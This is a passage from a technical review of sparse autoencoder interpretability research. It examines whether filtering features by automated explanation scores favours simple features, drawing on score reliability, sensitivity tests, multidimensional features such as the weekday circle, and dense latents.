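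Matching units to a list of concepts goes back to work on image-recognition networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the part of an image where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled, such as "lamp" or "grass". They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) similarly compared features from SAEs trained on a model of protein sequences with a database of protein annotations, and required an F1 above 0.5. This method doesn't need a language model to write or judge explanations. But a feature for something that isn't in the database will fail, however clear its behaviour, and so will a feature that combines several entries in a way the database doesn't. Simon and Zou also had a language model write descriptions of features, which can cover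 concepts that aren't in the database.

### RouteSAE and the activation cut-off of 15

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, filtered features by both activation strength and number of examples. Their method, RouteSAE, uses a small router to choose which layer of the model the SAE reads for each token. To compare it with other designs, they ran 10 million tokens through each SAE and kept only the contexts in which a feature's activation was above 15. They then dropped every feature with fewer than four such contexts and reported how many were left as the number of interpretable features, although no human or machine had yet tried to interpret them.

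RouteSAE had the most features above the cut-off of 15, with over 4,000. A TopK SAE had more than 3,000, two older designs (ReLU and Gated) had over 1,000 each, and Crosscoder, which reads several layers at once, had about 200. GPT-4o then rated 100 of these features from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5. Crosscoder's features averaged about 3.9, within the range of TopK's averages, which fell from just over 4.0 to 3.7 as more features were allowed to fire at once. The Crosscoder features that passed the cut-off were therefore about as good as TopK's, but there were far fewer of them. Shi and colleagues suspect that a lower cut-off would suit Crosscoder better.

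The other designs may have the same problem in a milder form. The penalty on total activation in ReLU SAEs pushes activations down, which makes a fixed cut-off harder to reach. That can't fully explain their low count, because researchers designed the Gated SAE to avoid this shrinkage and it did no better. Shi and colleagues show that a higher cut-off leaves fewer RouteSAE features, but those features have better ratings. They compare the methods only at a cut-off of 15, so it is unclear whether RouteSAE would still lead at 5 or 30.

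Unlike filters that favour simple features, this one may have removed the simplest, those that fire on a single token. Before dropping features with fewer than four contexts, Shi and colleagues grouped each feature's contexts by the token it fired on and kept the top two for each token. If they counted contexts after this step, as the order of their description suggests, a feature that fires on only one token would have had at most two contexts and been dropped.

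*ScopeSAE* repeats the comparison on the same language model with the same two cut-offs, but TopK comes out ahead of RouteSAE, with 2,916 features to 2,784. The paper's own method has 5,319. The cut-offs may not have caused the reversal, because the two RouteSAEs were probably quite different. In the repeat, the router chose the same layer 99.4% of the time, whereas Shi and colleagues report that theirs made substantial use of both shallow and deep layers.

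The filter also limits what readers can conclude from the ratings. Each SAE in *ScopeSAE* had 16,384 features. About 97% of TopK's features fired at least once on the test text, but only 18% of those passed the cut-offs. If the rated features were drawn from those that passed, as in the protocol that *ScopeSAE* follows, TopK's average rating of 4.15 describes less than a fifth of the features that fired. For the new method, 33% of the features that fired passed, and the average rating was 4.44. Since the new method had both the most passing features and the highest ratings, the filter is unlikely to explain its lead.

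### Features that fall silent on shortened text

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the clearest figures on a filter that may favour simple features. For each feature, Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 short passages, each containing an activating token and the ten tokens on either side of it. They showed these to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

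Unusually, the language model was not given a written explanation of the feature. In early tests, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were often too general. Leaving it out prevents a poor explanation from lowering the result.

Tian and colleagues included a feature only if it passed two filters. It needed at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text, and it had to still activate on at least 90% of its own examples after they were shortened. The second filter matters because if a feature doesn't activate on shortened versions of its own examples, its failure to activate on short new passages is not evidence about its sensitivity.

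The cost was high. In the smaller SAEs from SAEBench, with 4,000 to 65,000 features, the filtering removed 35% of features on average. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, it removed more as the SAEs got wider:

| Features in the SAE | Share removed |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 73% |
| 1 million | 79% |

The shortening test accounts for these losses. In the widest SAEs, an average of 2,278 features took the test and 485 passed.

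Some of the features that failed probably depend on text more than ten tokens back. The hypothetical feature for closing brackets, quotations and loops would fail whenever the opening bracket lay outside the excerpt. Other features may have failed because their activations were only just above zero, or just above the threshold that a JumpReLU SAE applies, so almost any change to the surrounding text could switch them off. Tian and colleagues did not sort the removed features into these groups, and the growing losses in wide SAEs fit either explanation. They say that the filter may bias their analysis towards simpler features that don't need longer contexts, and that requiring 15 examples leaves out rare features that could be important.

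Across 112 SAEs from SAEBench, filtering with the shortening test also raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. When Tian and colleagues grouped these SAEs by model, size and design, the group averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 before the test and were all between 0.978 and 0.987 after it. Someone who saw only the later figures would conclude that the SAEs hardly differ. Part of the earlier spread was an artefact, because a feature that needs a long context can't fire on a short passage, however reliable it is. But the SAEs clearly differ in how many features they lose, and averaging over the remaining features hides this.

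The study's main conclusion is that wider SAEs have less sensitive features. Average sensitivity in the Gemma Scope SAEs fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. This conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the filter, because the trend held at every cut-off that Tian and colleagues tried for the shortening test.

### High scores with low sensitivity, and the reverse

Tian and colleagues then compared sensitivity with SAEBench's interpretability score in one Gemma Scope SAE of about 1 million features. They drew 10,000 features at random, of which 2,061 passed the filters. The correlation between sensitivity and score was only 0.24.

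Of these features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9, which Tian and colleagues treat as highly interpretable. Yet 82 of them, or 6%, fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages were the problem, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating text. So the features were mostly failing to fire on the kind of input that usually activates them. But the passages may have been the problem for three of the eight high-scoring features that had a sensitivity of zero, because those passages opened with the word meant to activate the feature.

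A feature can have low sensitivity and still be reliable. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that fires when a word appears for the second time, if "board" followed it the first time. After "blackboard", for example, the feature fires on the next "black", and the model predicts "board" again. In 1 million tokens, they found 68 places that fitted this pattern but where the feature did not fire. They read all 68 and found that "board" would have been a poor prediction in each, often because the context made another word more likely. The feature therefore fires under a narrower condition than its description states. The same may be true of some of the 82 features, since people comparing short passages by eye could easily overlook such a condition.

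The opposite mismatch matters more for hard filtering. Some features scored 0.6 or less but had a sensitivity of at least 0.8. Tian and colleagues show eight of these, picked at random, and say that they tend to be interpretable. They attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. This is consistent with how SAEBench calculates scores. For a rarely firing feature, a score below 0.6 usually means that the judge picked wrong passages, since picking none would have scored higher. Eight features is a small sample, though, and the researchers judged their interpretability themselves. The people who rated passages saw only features that scored at least 0.9.

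A cut-off at 0.9 would therefore keep some features that miss much of what they seem to represent, and drop others that a person could understand. Tian and colleagues' data show how often the first error occurs, but not the second.

### Scoring the same feature again

If noise is behind some of the low scores, then scoring the same feature a second time should often give a different result. van der Ben and colleagues tested this with about 250 features from each of their two models. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

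- the random draw of activating passages (five draws of ten, from the 100 strongest)
- the body of text (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia, and computer code)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

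$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. At 0, knowing which feature a score belongs to doesn't help to predict it, and estimates can come out slightly below 0. By the usual convention, anything under 0.5 is poor. The table gives the results for Pythia first and Apertus second:

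| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Low reliability across different bodies of text isn't necessarily a fault, because a feature for computer code ought to behave differently on Wikipedia. But the random draw is an arbitrary choice that few readers of a paper would think to ask about, and it made all four scores unreliable.

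The draw also determines which features score highest. Suppose a researcher picks the ten highest-scoring of about 240 Pythia features. Two lists of ten chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. Converted to this measure, van der Ben and colleagues' figures imply that lists from two different draws shared fewer than one feature under simulation, detection or purity, and two or three under fuzzing. When only the wording of the explanation changed, about nine of the ten features under detection stayed the same.

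Rewording an explanation affects its score less than a new draw does, because a paraphrase is scored on the same passages as the original, whereas a new draw changes them. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, along the lines of "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The explanation changed too little to cause a swing of that size, so the passages must have caused it. Fuzzing, however, was unreliable even under paraphrase. The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more reliable, but detection was about as reliable when GPT-4o mini wrote them.

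The lowest figures in the table should not be taken at face value, partly because the ICC is a ratio and will be low if the features hardly differ, even when the errors are small. In the experiment with random draws, the standard deviation of detection scores across Pythia features was only 0.05 to 0.06. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The typical difference between features was therefore about one answer, which is too small for any test to rank them reliably. A sample with a wider spread of scores would give a higher ICC.

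Second, the average simulation score over all the Pythia features was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another, a difference too large to be chance in an average over more than 200 features. The Apertus averages varied almost as much, and the five draws fell in the same order for both models. Something that affected all features seems to have changed between draws, which lowers the ICC for simulation for reasons unrelated to individual features. A uniform shift can't explain the unstable rankings, though, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged, and the top tens still barely overlapped. The detection averages hardly changed between draws.

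### Passing the test without the explanation

Repeating a test can't reveal an error that occurs every time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked whether a simple rule could get a good score by looking only at how the test passages were constructed. The main case is a set of fuzzing tests (tests with marked tokens) stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small.

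The software that built these tests marked tokens differently in the two kinds of passage. In an activating passage, it marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, it marked as many tokens as the average number with any activation in the activating passages. Inactive passages therefore had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number in the inactive passages, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. A version of the rule without that number still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844, though the comparison was inconclusive on a small set of Gemma tests.

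The language models don't appear to have used this. Chen found no sign that their answers depended on the number of marks, and matching the marks didn't change the average score of the one model tested this way. The results cast doubt on what the level of a score means, but they don't show that published rankings are wrong. On these passages, a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores higher than 0.84, so a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is weak evidence on its own that an explanation is good.

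An error that raises or lowers all the scores can leave their ranking unchanged but alter which features pass a fixed cut-off. Chen also ran simulation tests with a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among set answers instead of writing text. For 44 of 49 features, the score was higher on Neuronpedia's short stored passages than on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. A follow-up experiment traced the gap to passage length. The same feature with the same explanation could therefore pass a cut-off on one set of passages and fail it on the other. The scores still depended on the explanations, since Jev's average correlation on the ordinary text was 0.33 when it was given the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

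SAEBench escapes the problem with marks, because its judge sees unmarked passages.

### How often a feature lands on the wrong side

The effect of an unreliable score on a cut-off is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let a feature's observed score $S$ be the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$ that follows a normal distribution. The true score is the average the feature would get if someone repeated the same test endlessly. It isn't a measure of how well anyone could understand the feature by other means. If the observed scores have standard deviation $\sigma_S$ and reliability $\rho$, the standard deviation of the error is

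$$\sigma_E = \sigma_S\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Take a spread of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.5, the lowest value that van der Ben and colleagues would accept. Then $\sigma_E = 0.10 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.07$. With a cut-off of 0.70, the probability that a feature with a true score of 0.75 fails is

$$P(S < 0.70) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.70 - 0.75}{0.07}\right) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The filter drops about one in four such features by bad luck, and by symmetry it lets through about one in four features with a true score of 0.65. The next table gives the probability of failing for other true scores and reliabilities. The lowest reliability, 0.18, is the one for detection across random draws in Pythia.

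| True score | Reliability 0.18 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

If true scores are also normally distributed and the cut-off is at their average, a test with a reliability of 0.5 puts a quarter of all features on the wrong side. Repeating the test would move a third of all features across the cut-off. With a reliability of 0.18, 44% would cross it, close to the 50% expected if features were sorted at random.

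If the errors are independent, averaging four draws halves $\sigma_E$ to 0.035 and lowers the chance of losing the feature with a true score of 0.75 from 24% to 8%, but it takes four times as much scoring. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the draws share, such as one caused by passages that are too short for the feature.

The table shows that random error affects some features more than others. A feature that fires on one word and has a true score of 0.95 is safe at every reliability listed. If complex features tend to have true scores closer to the cut-off, a noisy test will discard more of them, including some that an exact test would have kept.

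## Why complex features tend to score low

Complex features have lower true scores than simple ones only for some kinds of complexity. Features with other kinds still score high, and they pass the filter with explanations that make them look simpler than they are.

### Kinds of complexity and where scoring loses them

The most obvious kind of complex feature has several separate triggers. A hypothetical example is a feature that fires before a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark and the end of a loop. The explainer has to see an example of every trigger, then either work out what they share or list them all, usually in one sentence. Some researchers would want such a feature to score low. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) says automated scoring aims to measure whether features respond to "coherent, singular concepts". On that view, having three triggers is a fault unless someone can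 show that they form one concept.

Short windows can hide a feature's dependence on distant context. If a feature fires on "she" only when the text introduced the woman as a surgeon two hundred tokens earlier, the explainer will write something like "the pronoun 'she'", and the scorer will wrongly accept every inactive passage that contains the word. Longer windows would help, but Paulo and colleagues point out that they would require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer model. On a fixed budget, lengthening the windows to capture distant context therefore makes the pipeline worse at identifying features with several separate triggers. Paulo and colleagues also report that 32 tokens are enough for most features.

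A graded feature's activation varies in strength with some property of the text. Suppose it rises with formality, from 0 in a chat to 2 in a newspaper report and 10 in a contract. An explainer that gets only the strongest activations will find contracts and write "legal language". If the test includes weaker activations, the scorer will get the newspaper reports wrong and the score will fall. If the test uses only strong ones, the feature will score well under the wrong explanation. Getting the degrees right can raise an explanation's score under simulation, which compares predicted and actual activation strengths, but not under detection or fuzzing, which test only whether the feature fires.

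A feature may also respond to a word only when it has a particular meaning. For example, it might fire on "fine" as a grudging reply, but not as praise or as a penalty. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ask whether automatic descriptions could hide this dependence on context in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a philosophical and experimental check of Anthropic's claims about SAEs. Tests seldom expose a description that names only the word, such as "the word bank" for the river feature, because random inactive passages rarely contain the word at all.

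Finally, a feature's role may be visible only in the model's output, as with Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature. The explainer is given text that activated the feature, so it has to infer the feature's effect on the output from that text alone.

| Kind of complexity | Where scoring loses it | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | Few examples, one-sentence explanations | Lower |
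| Distant context | Short windows | Lower |
| Graded response | Strongest activations only, yes-or-no tests | Lower if the test includes weak activations |
| Meaning shifts with context | Easy random negatives | Often none |
| Role visible only in the output | Evidence from activating text alone | Lower |
| Concept spread over several directions | Scoring one feature at a time | Often none |

### Concepts spread over several directions

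In the last row of the table, the concept is larger than any one SAE feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps some of the inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two smaller features that are either statistically independent or never active together. The paper suggests the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of independent features, and breeds of dog, each with its own direction, as an example of features that don't occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

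The best-known example from Engels and colleagues is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, as the researchers confirmed by intervening on the circle.

The sparsity penalty favours splitting the circle among many features that each cover a small part of it. If Sunday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, Monday is a seventh of the way round, at about 51 degrees. An SAE could cover the circle with four directions (right, up, left and down), but rebuilding Monday would then take two active features, with activations of 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of about 1.4. If Monday has its own direction, one feature with an activation of 1 is enough.

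Each of these features may look simple. One fires on "Monday", another on "Tuesday", and both would probably pass any cut-off. But seven separate explanations don't show that the days lie in order or that the model uses this order in its calculations. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping SAE features with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shape of the result. If a filter had first removed some of a group's features, the shape would have had gaps.

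Researchers now dispute how much the separate explanations leave out. Engels and colleagues argued that the circle represents time continuously, so that "early on Tuesday" lies a little towards Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the representation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts of ordinary text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

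On this evidence, seven explanations, one for each day of the week, leave out how the days are arranged, but they don't leave out any meanings between days. The weekday circle is one case, though, and Gupta and colleagues recommend testing other such shapes separately.

### The argument for a bias, premise by premise

The general argument that hard filtering favours simple features has four steps:

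1. The explainer and the scorer get only a small sample of what a feature does.
2. A complex feature takes more evidence to work out and a longer description to state.
3. Complex features therefore tend to get worse explanations and lower scores.
4. A cut-off therefore removes them more often.

The explainer gets only a small sample of a feature's activations, ranging from ten short passages per feature in the pipeline of van der Ben and colleagues to forty in that of Paulo and colleagues. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand would have about 10,000 activations in 10 million tokens. A small sample may still be enough to explain the feature, as when all ten passages contain "Thursday".

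The second premise conflates finding a rule with stating it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on a task that shows the difference. The input is a list of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature is the value of one input. A hard feature is on when an odd number of four particular inputs are 1. The hard rule fits in one sentence, and there are only 35,960 ways to choose four inputs from 32. Each activating example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so about twenty examples are nearly always enough to identify the right one. But each of the four inputs is 1 in only half of the activating examples, just like the irrelevant inputs, so an explainer that looks for what the examples have in common will find nothing.

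A complex rule can also be easy to state, because languages have short words for complicated things. Sarcasm is hard to define in a line, but "sarcastic remarks" is a good explanation if the explainer and the scorer both recognise sarcasm. "Errors in code" describes most of what Templeton and colleagues' many-sided code feature responds to. The premise holds best for features that match no existing word. Researchers might learn the most from these features, since they would reveal distinctions that people don't make.

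### What an unexplained trigger does to a score

The third premise depends on the test, and an invented example shows how. Suppose the scorer correctly accepts 95% of the passages that fit an explanation and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. Let $c$ be the share of a feature's active passages that its explanation covers. If none of the inactive passages fits the explanation, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{[0.95c + 0.05(1-c)] + 0.95}{2} = 0.5 + 0.45c$$

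| Feature | Share covered | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger, explained | 1 | 0.95 |
| Three equal triggers, one explained | 1/3 | 0.65 |
| Three equal triggers, two explained | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Three equal triggers, all explained | 1 | 0.95 |
| Triggers split 80%, 10% and 10%, largest explained | 0.8 | 0.86 |

With a cut-off of 0.70, the feature with three equal triggers fails when its explanation covers only one of them. The fourth row shows that having several triggers doesn't lower the score unless the explanation leaves some out.

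If the explainer gets ten active passages chosen at random, the sample will omit at least one of three equally common triggers only about 5% of the time. It will omit a trigger that accounts for 5% of the activations about 60% of the time, but leaving that trigger out of the explanation lowers the score by only 0.02. So for features with a handful of triggers, random sampling mostly misses those that have little effect on the score.

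Features with many triggers score lower. If a feature has twenty equally common triggers, ten random passages will include 40% of them on average, and an explanation that lists every trigger in those passages will score about 0.68. With forty passages the score rises to about 0.89, provided the explainer writes out such a long list.

If the explainer sees only the strongest activations, and brackets happen to produce those for the closing feature, its explanation will leave out quotations and loops, however many of the top passages it is given. The score then drops to 0.65 if the test passages cover the whole range of activations. If the test passages also come from the top, they all involve brackets, and the feature scores 0.95 even though two thirds of its behaviour is unexplained.

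The third premise is therefore only partly right. Complex features get lower scores when a pipeline tests explanations on a wide range of passages. When the pipeline uses the strongest activations and easy negatives instead, complex features often pass with explanations that are too simple. In both cases, someone who reads the surviving explanations will overestimate how simple the features are, but a lower cut-off would help only in the first case.

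### From lower scores to a skewed set

If complex features do score lower, the fourth premise follows by arithmetic. For example, if 80% of 700 simple features and 30% of 300 complex features pass the cut-off, 560 simple and 90 complex features remain. Complex features fall from 30% of the set to about 14%, and they make up 210 of the 350 features the filter removes.

These pass rates are invented, but the lower one isn't extravagant. With the random error of 0.07 assumed in the previous section, a feature with a true score of 0.65 passes a cut-off of 0.70 about one time in four. The result depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates:

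$$\frac{\text{complex}}{\text{simple}}\text{ after} = \frac{\text{complex}}{\text{simple}}\text{ before} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of complex}}{\text{pass rate of simple}}$$

If 70% of the complex features passed instead of 30%, they would still make up 27% of the filtered set, and few conclusions would change. Whether the bias is serious therefore depends on the pass rates, which have to be measured.

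### One complex feature or several merged ones

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that filtering loses much. The closing feature might be three unrelated features that an SAE combined into one unit because it had too few units to represent them separately. The low score would then be correct, since the unit wouldn't correspond to anything in the model.

Activating examples alone can't show whether a feature represents one concept or merges several, but forcing the feature on and reading what the model writes might. If the feature represents "something is about to close", the model should close whatever is open. If it is a merger, it might push the model towards brackets, quotation marks and loop endings at once, whatever the text. Training a larger SAE is a weaker test because, although a merged feature should split, larger SAEs also split features that represent one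 concept.

Kim and colleagues provide the best figures for doubting that low-scoring features are often complex. Three experts used the group's tool, DECODE, to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They judged 45% to 51% of the features well explained, 43% to 46% noisy, meaning that the activating examples had no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% to have a pattern that the explainers had missed. If that is right, most badly explained features have no coherent pattern to explain, and better explanations would help with few of them.

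But the experts didn't inspect most of these features. Each gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of label with a more careful set of reference labels. Averaged over the categories, the $F_1$ score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels and only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The experts' hand labels marked features as noisy 61 times and as having a missed pattern 20 times, a ratio of about three to one. After the classifier had labelled the remaining features, the ratio was between five and nine to one. The hand labels aren't a fair sample either, because the tool had steered the experts towards informative cases.

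The definition of "noisy" also matters, because the experts looked for a pattern shared by 20 activating examples per feature. A feature with many triggers, or one whose role is visible only in the output, could easily fail that test. Kim and colleagues say that polysemantic and output-based features may need a category of their own. Experts could also miss a simple pattern at first. One rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature because few of the examples seemed to fit, then changed the label after noticing that phrases like "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. Another wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature fired, but the tool didn't allow it.

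So the experts' result supports the view that many low-scoring features are noise, but it can't show how many of the "noisy" ones are complex.

### Few direct measurements

Measuring the complexity of a large random sample of features and comparing it with their scores would show whether complex features tend to score low, but such direct measurements are scarce. OpenAI's remark that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons was an impression, and Tian and colleagues noted that their filter might favour simpler features but did not test this.

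There is at least a promising measure of one kind of complexity. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how widely a feature draws on the text before it. Let $z$ be the feature's activation on some token and $x_t$ the vector that represents the token at position $t$ when it enters the model. Then

$$J(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'} J(t')}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

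$J(t)$ measures how much a small change to the token at position $t$ changes the activation, and $p(t)$ turns these influences into shares that add up to 1. The nonlocality $H$ is the entropy of the shares, averaged over passages on which the feature fires. It is 0 if one token has all the influence and 5 bits if 32 tokens have equal influence. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name Robert has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits.

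To check that nonlocality tracks abstractness, Lin and colleagues took 100 features that fire more in a model's reasoning than in other text and inserted their typical trigger words into unrelated passages. The words alone strongly activated 46 of the features, while 21 context-dependent features responded little or not at all. In random pairs of one feature from each group, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and the SAE.

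In one SAE with about 65,000 features, the average nonlocality was 5.05 bits, equivalent to sensitivity spread evenly over 33 tokens. That is longer than Paulo and colleagues' 32-token passages and well above SAEBench's 21 tokens. But a reader may not need to see every token a feature is sensitive to in order to understand it. Even the features that responded to trigger words alone averaged more than 4 bits. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found that short passages suffice for most features.

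Lin and colleagues also show that a feature's explanation is a poor guide to its nonlocality. The uncertainty feature has the explanation "conditional language and uncertainty expressions". A feature with an almost identical explanation, "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", has a nonlocality of only 1.4 bits, so it probably responds to a word or two. A feature that detects a word can therefore have nearly the same one-sentence explanation as one that depends on a whole passage.

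These comparisons concern the wording of explanations, not their scores. A direct test of the bias would measure nonlocality and a detection score for the same unfiltered features, then repeat the scoring with longer passages. If short windows cause the bias, features with high nonlocality should score lower than other features at first, and the gap should close with longer passages.

### Selection before any filter

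Everything so far assumes that the SAE has found the complex features. It may not have, because the model itself may represent them faintly. Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to report the easy and the hard feature through separate outputs, until they were right about both on new inputs. They then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each feature accounted for:

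$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi - W f \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the layer's activation vector minus its average, $f$ is the feature's value, and $W$ is the best linear prediction of $\phi$ from $f$. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for this experiment of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, although the network computes both equally well.

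The hard feature affects the network's output even though its signal in the activations is weak. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network changed its answer about that feature but not about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than the easy feature required. But a researcher who simplified the layer by keeping only the two directions with the most variation would have lost the hard feature completely, and would have needed to keep at least four to start recovering it.

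The experiments point to two causes. First, networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more of the representation. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the easy and hard features but didn't close it. Second, a network can represent a hard feature in more ways, so the feature's variance may be spread over intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of that feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

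The general pattern was known before the work on SAEs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks trained on an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone. Easy features also produced more consistent representations across training runs, so a researcher who trusts only what recurs across runs would tend to favour them too. However, some image networks favoured shape over colour, even though colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training methods produced a slight preference for hard features.

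In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word, since the features do differ, but argue that researchers' inferences are biased either way. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect, and add that this would be worse if those signals were also the simplest to interpret.

SAE training could inherit the problem because it rewards accurate reconstruction, and a faint feature contributes little to the reconstruction error. Suppose a feature adds an amount $a$ to the activations along a direction of its own. With the loss from the first section, the SAE chooses the feature activation $f$ that minimises

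$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

For a feature of strength $a$ and a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best SAE activation is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. When two features are active equally often and one has ten times the variance of the other, that feature is about 3.2 times as strong. If their strengths are 3.2 and 1 and $\lambda = 2.5$, the threshold is 1.25, so the SAE represents the stronger feature with an activation of 1.95 and leaves out the weaker one. TopK SAEs don't have this penalty, but they also disadvantage weak features because they keep only the largest activations.

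Lampinen and colleagues raise this only as a possibility for SAEs. They studied small networks on artificial tasks, and a large SAE with a low penalty can capture quite faint features. An SAE might also find the intermediate steps of a complex computation and give each its own feature. Each step could then have a short explanation and a high score, and the complex feature would be missing from the results even though no filter had removed it.

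## Features that looked uninterpretable and proved to have a function

SAEs find some complex features, and researchers have occasionally worked out the function of a group that had looked like noise. The best-studied group is the dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found roles for several kinds in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, though they could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

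### Why researchers distrusted dense features

SAEs are meant to be sparse, so a feature that fires on a third of all tokens looks like a training failure. Its activating examples seldom help explain it, because they have little in common. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers say they had often assumed such activity was noise.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, gave a plausible account of how training could produce these features. A penalty on the number of active features controls only the average firing rate, so two features that fire on 1% and 19% of tokens incur the same total penalty as two that fire on 10% each. The loss therefore doesn't discourage a feature that is on much of the time if it helps with reconstruction. In their experiments, features that fired more often also tended to have lower interpretability scores. They devised a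 penalty that largely eliminates very frequent features, but they weren't sure these features should be eliminated, since they might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted.

### Removing the subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. They took an SAE trained on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense features span, meaning all the vectors that combinations of their directions can produce. They removed this subspace from every activation vector $x$:

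$$x' = x - \sum_k (u_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

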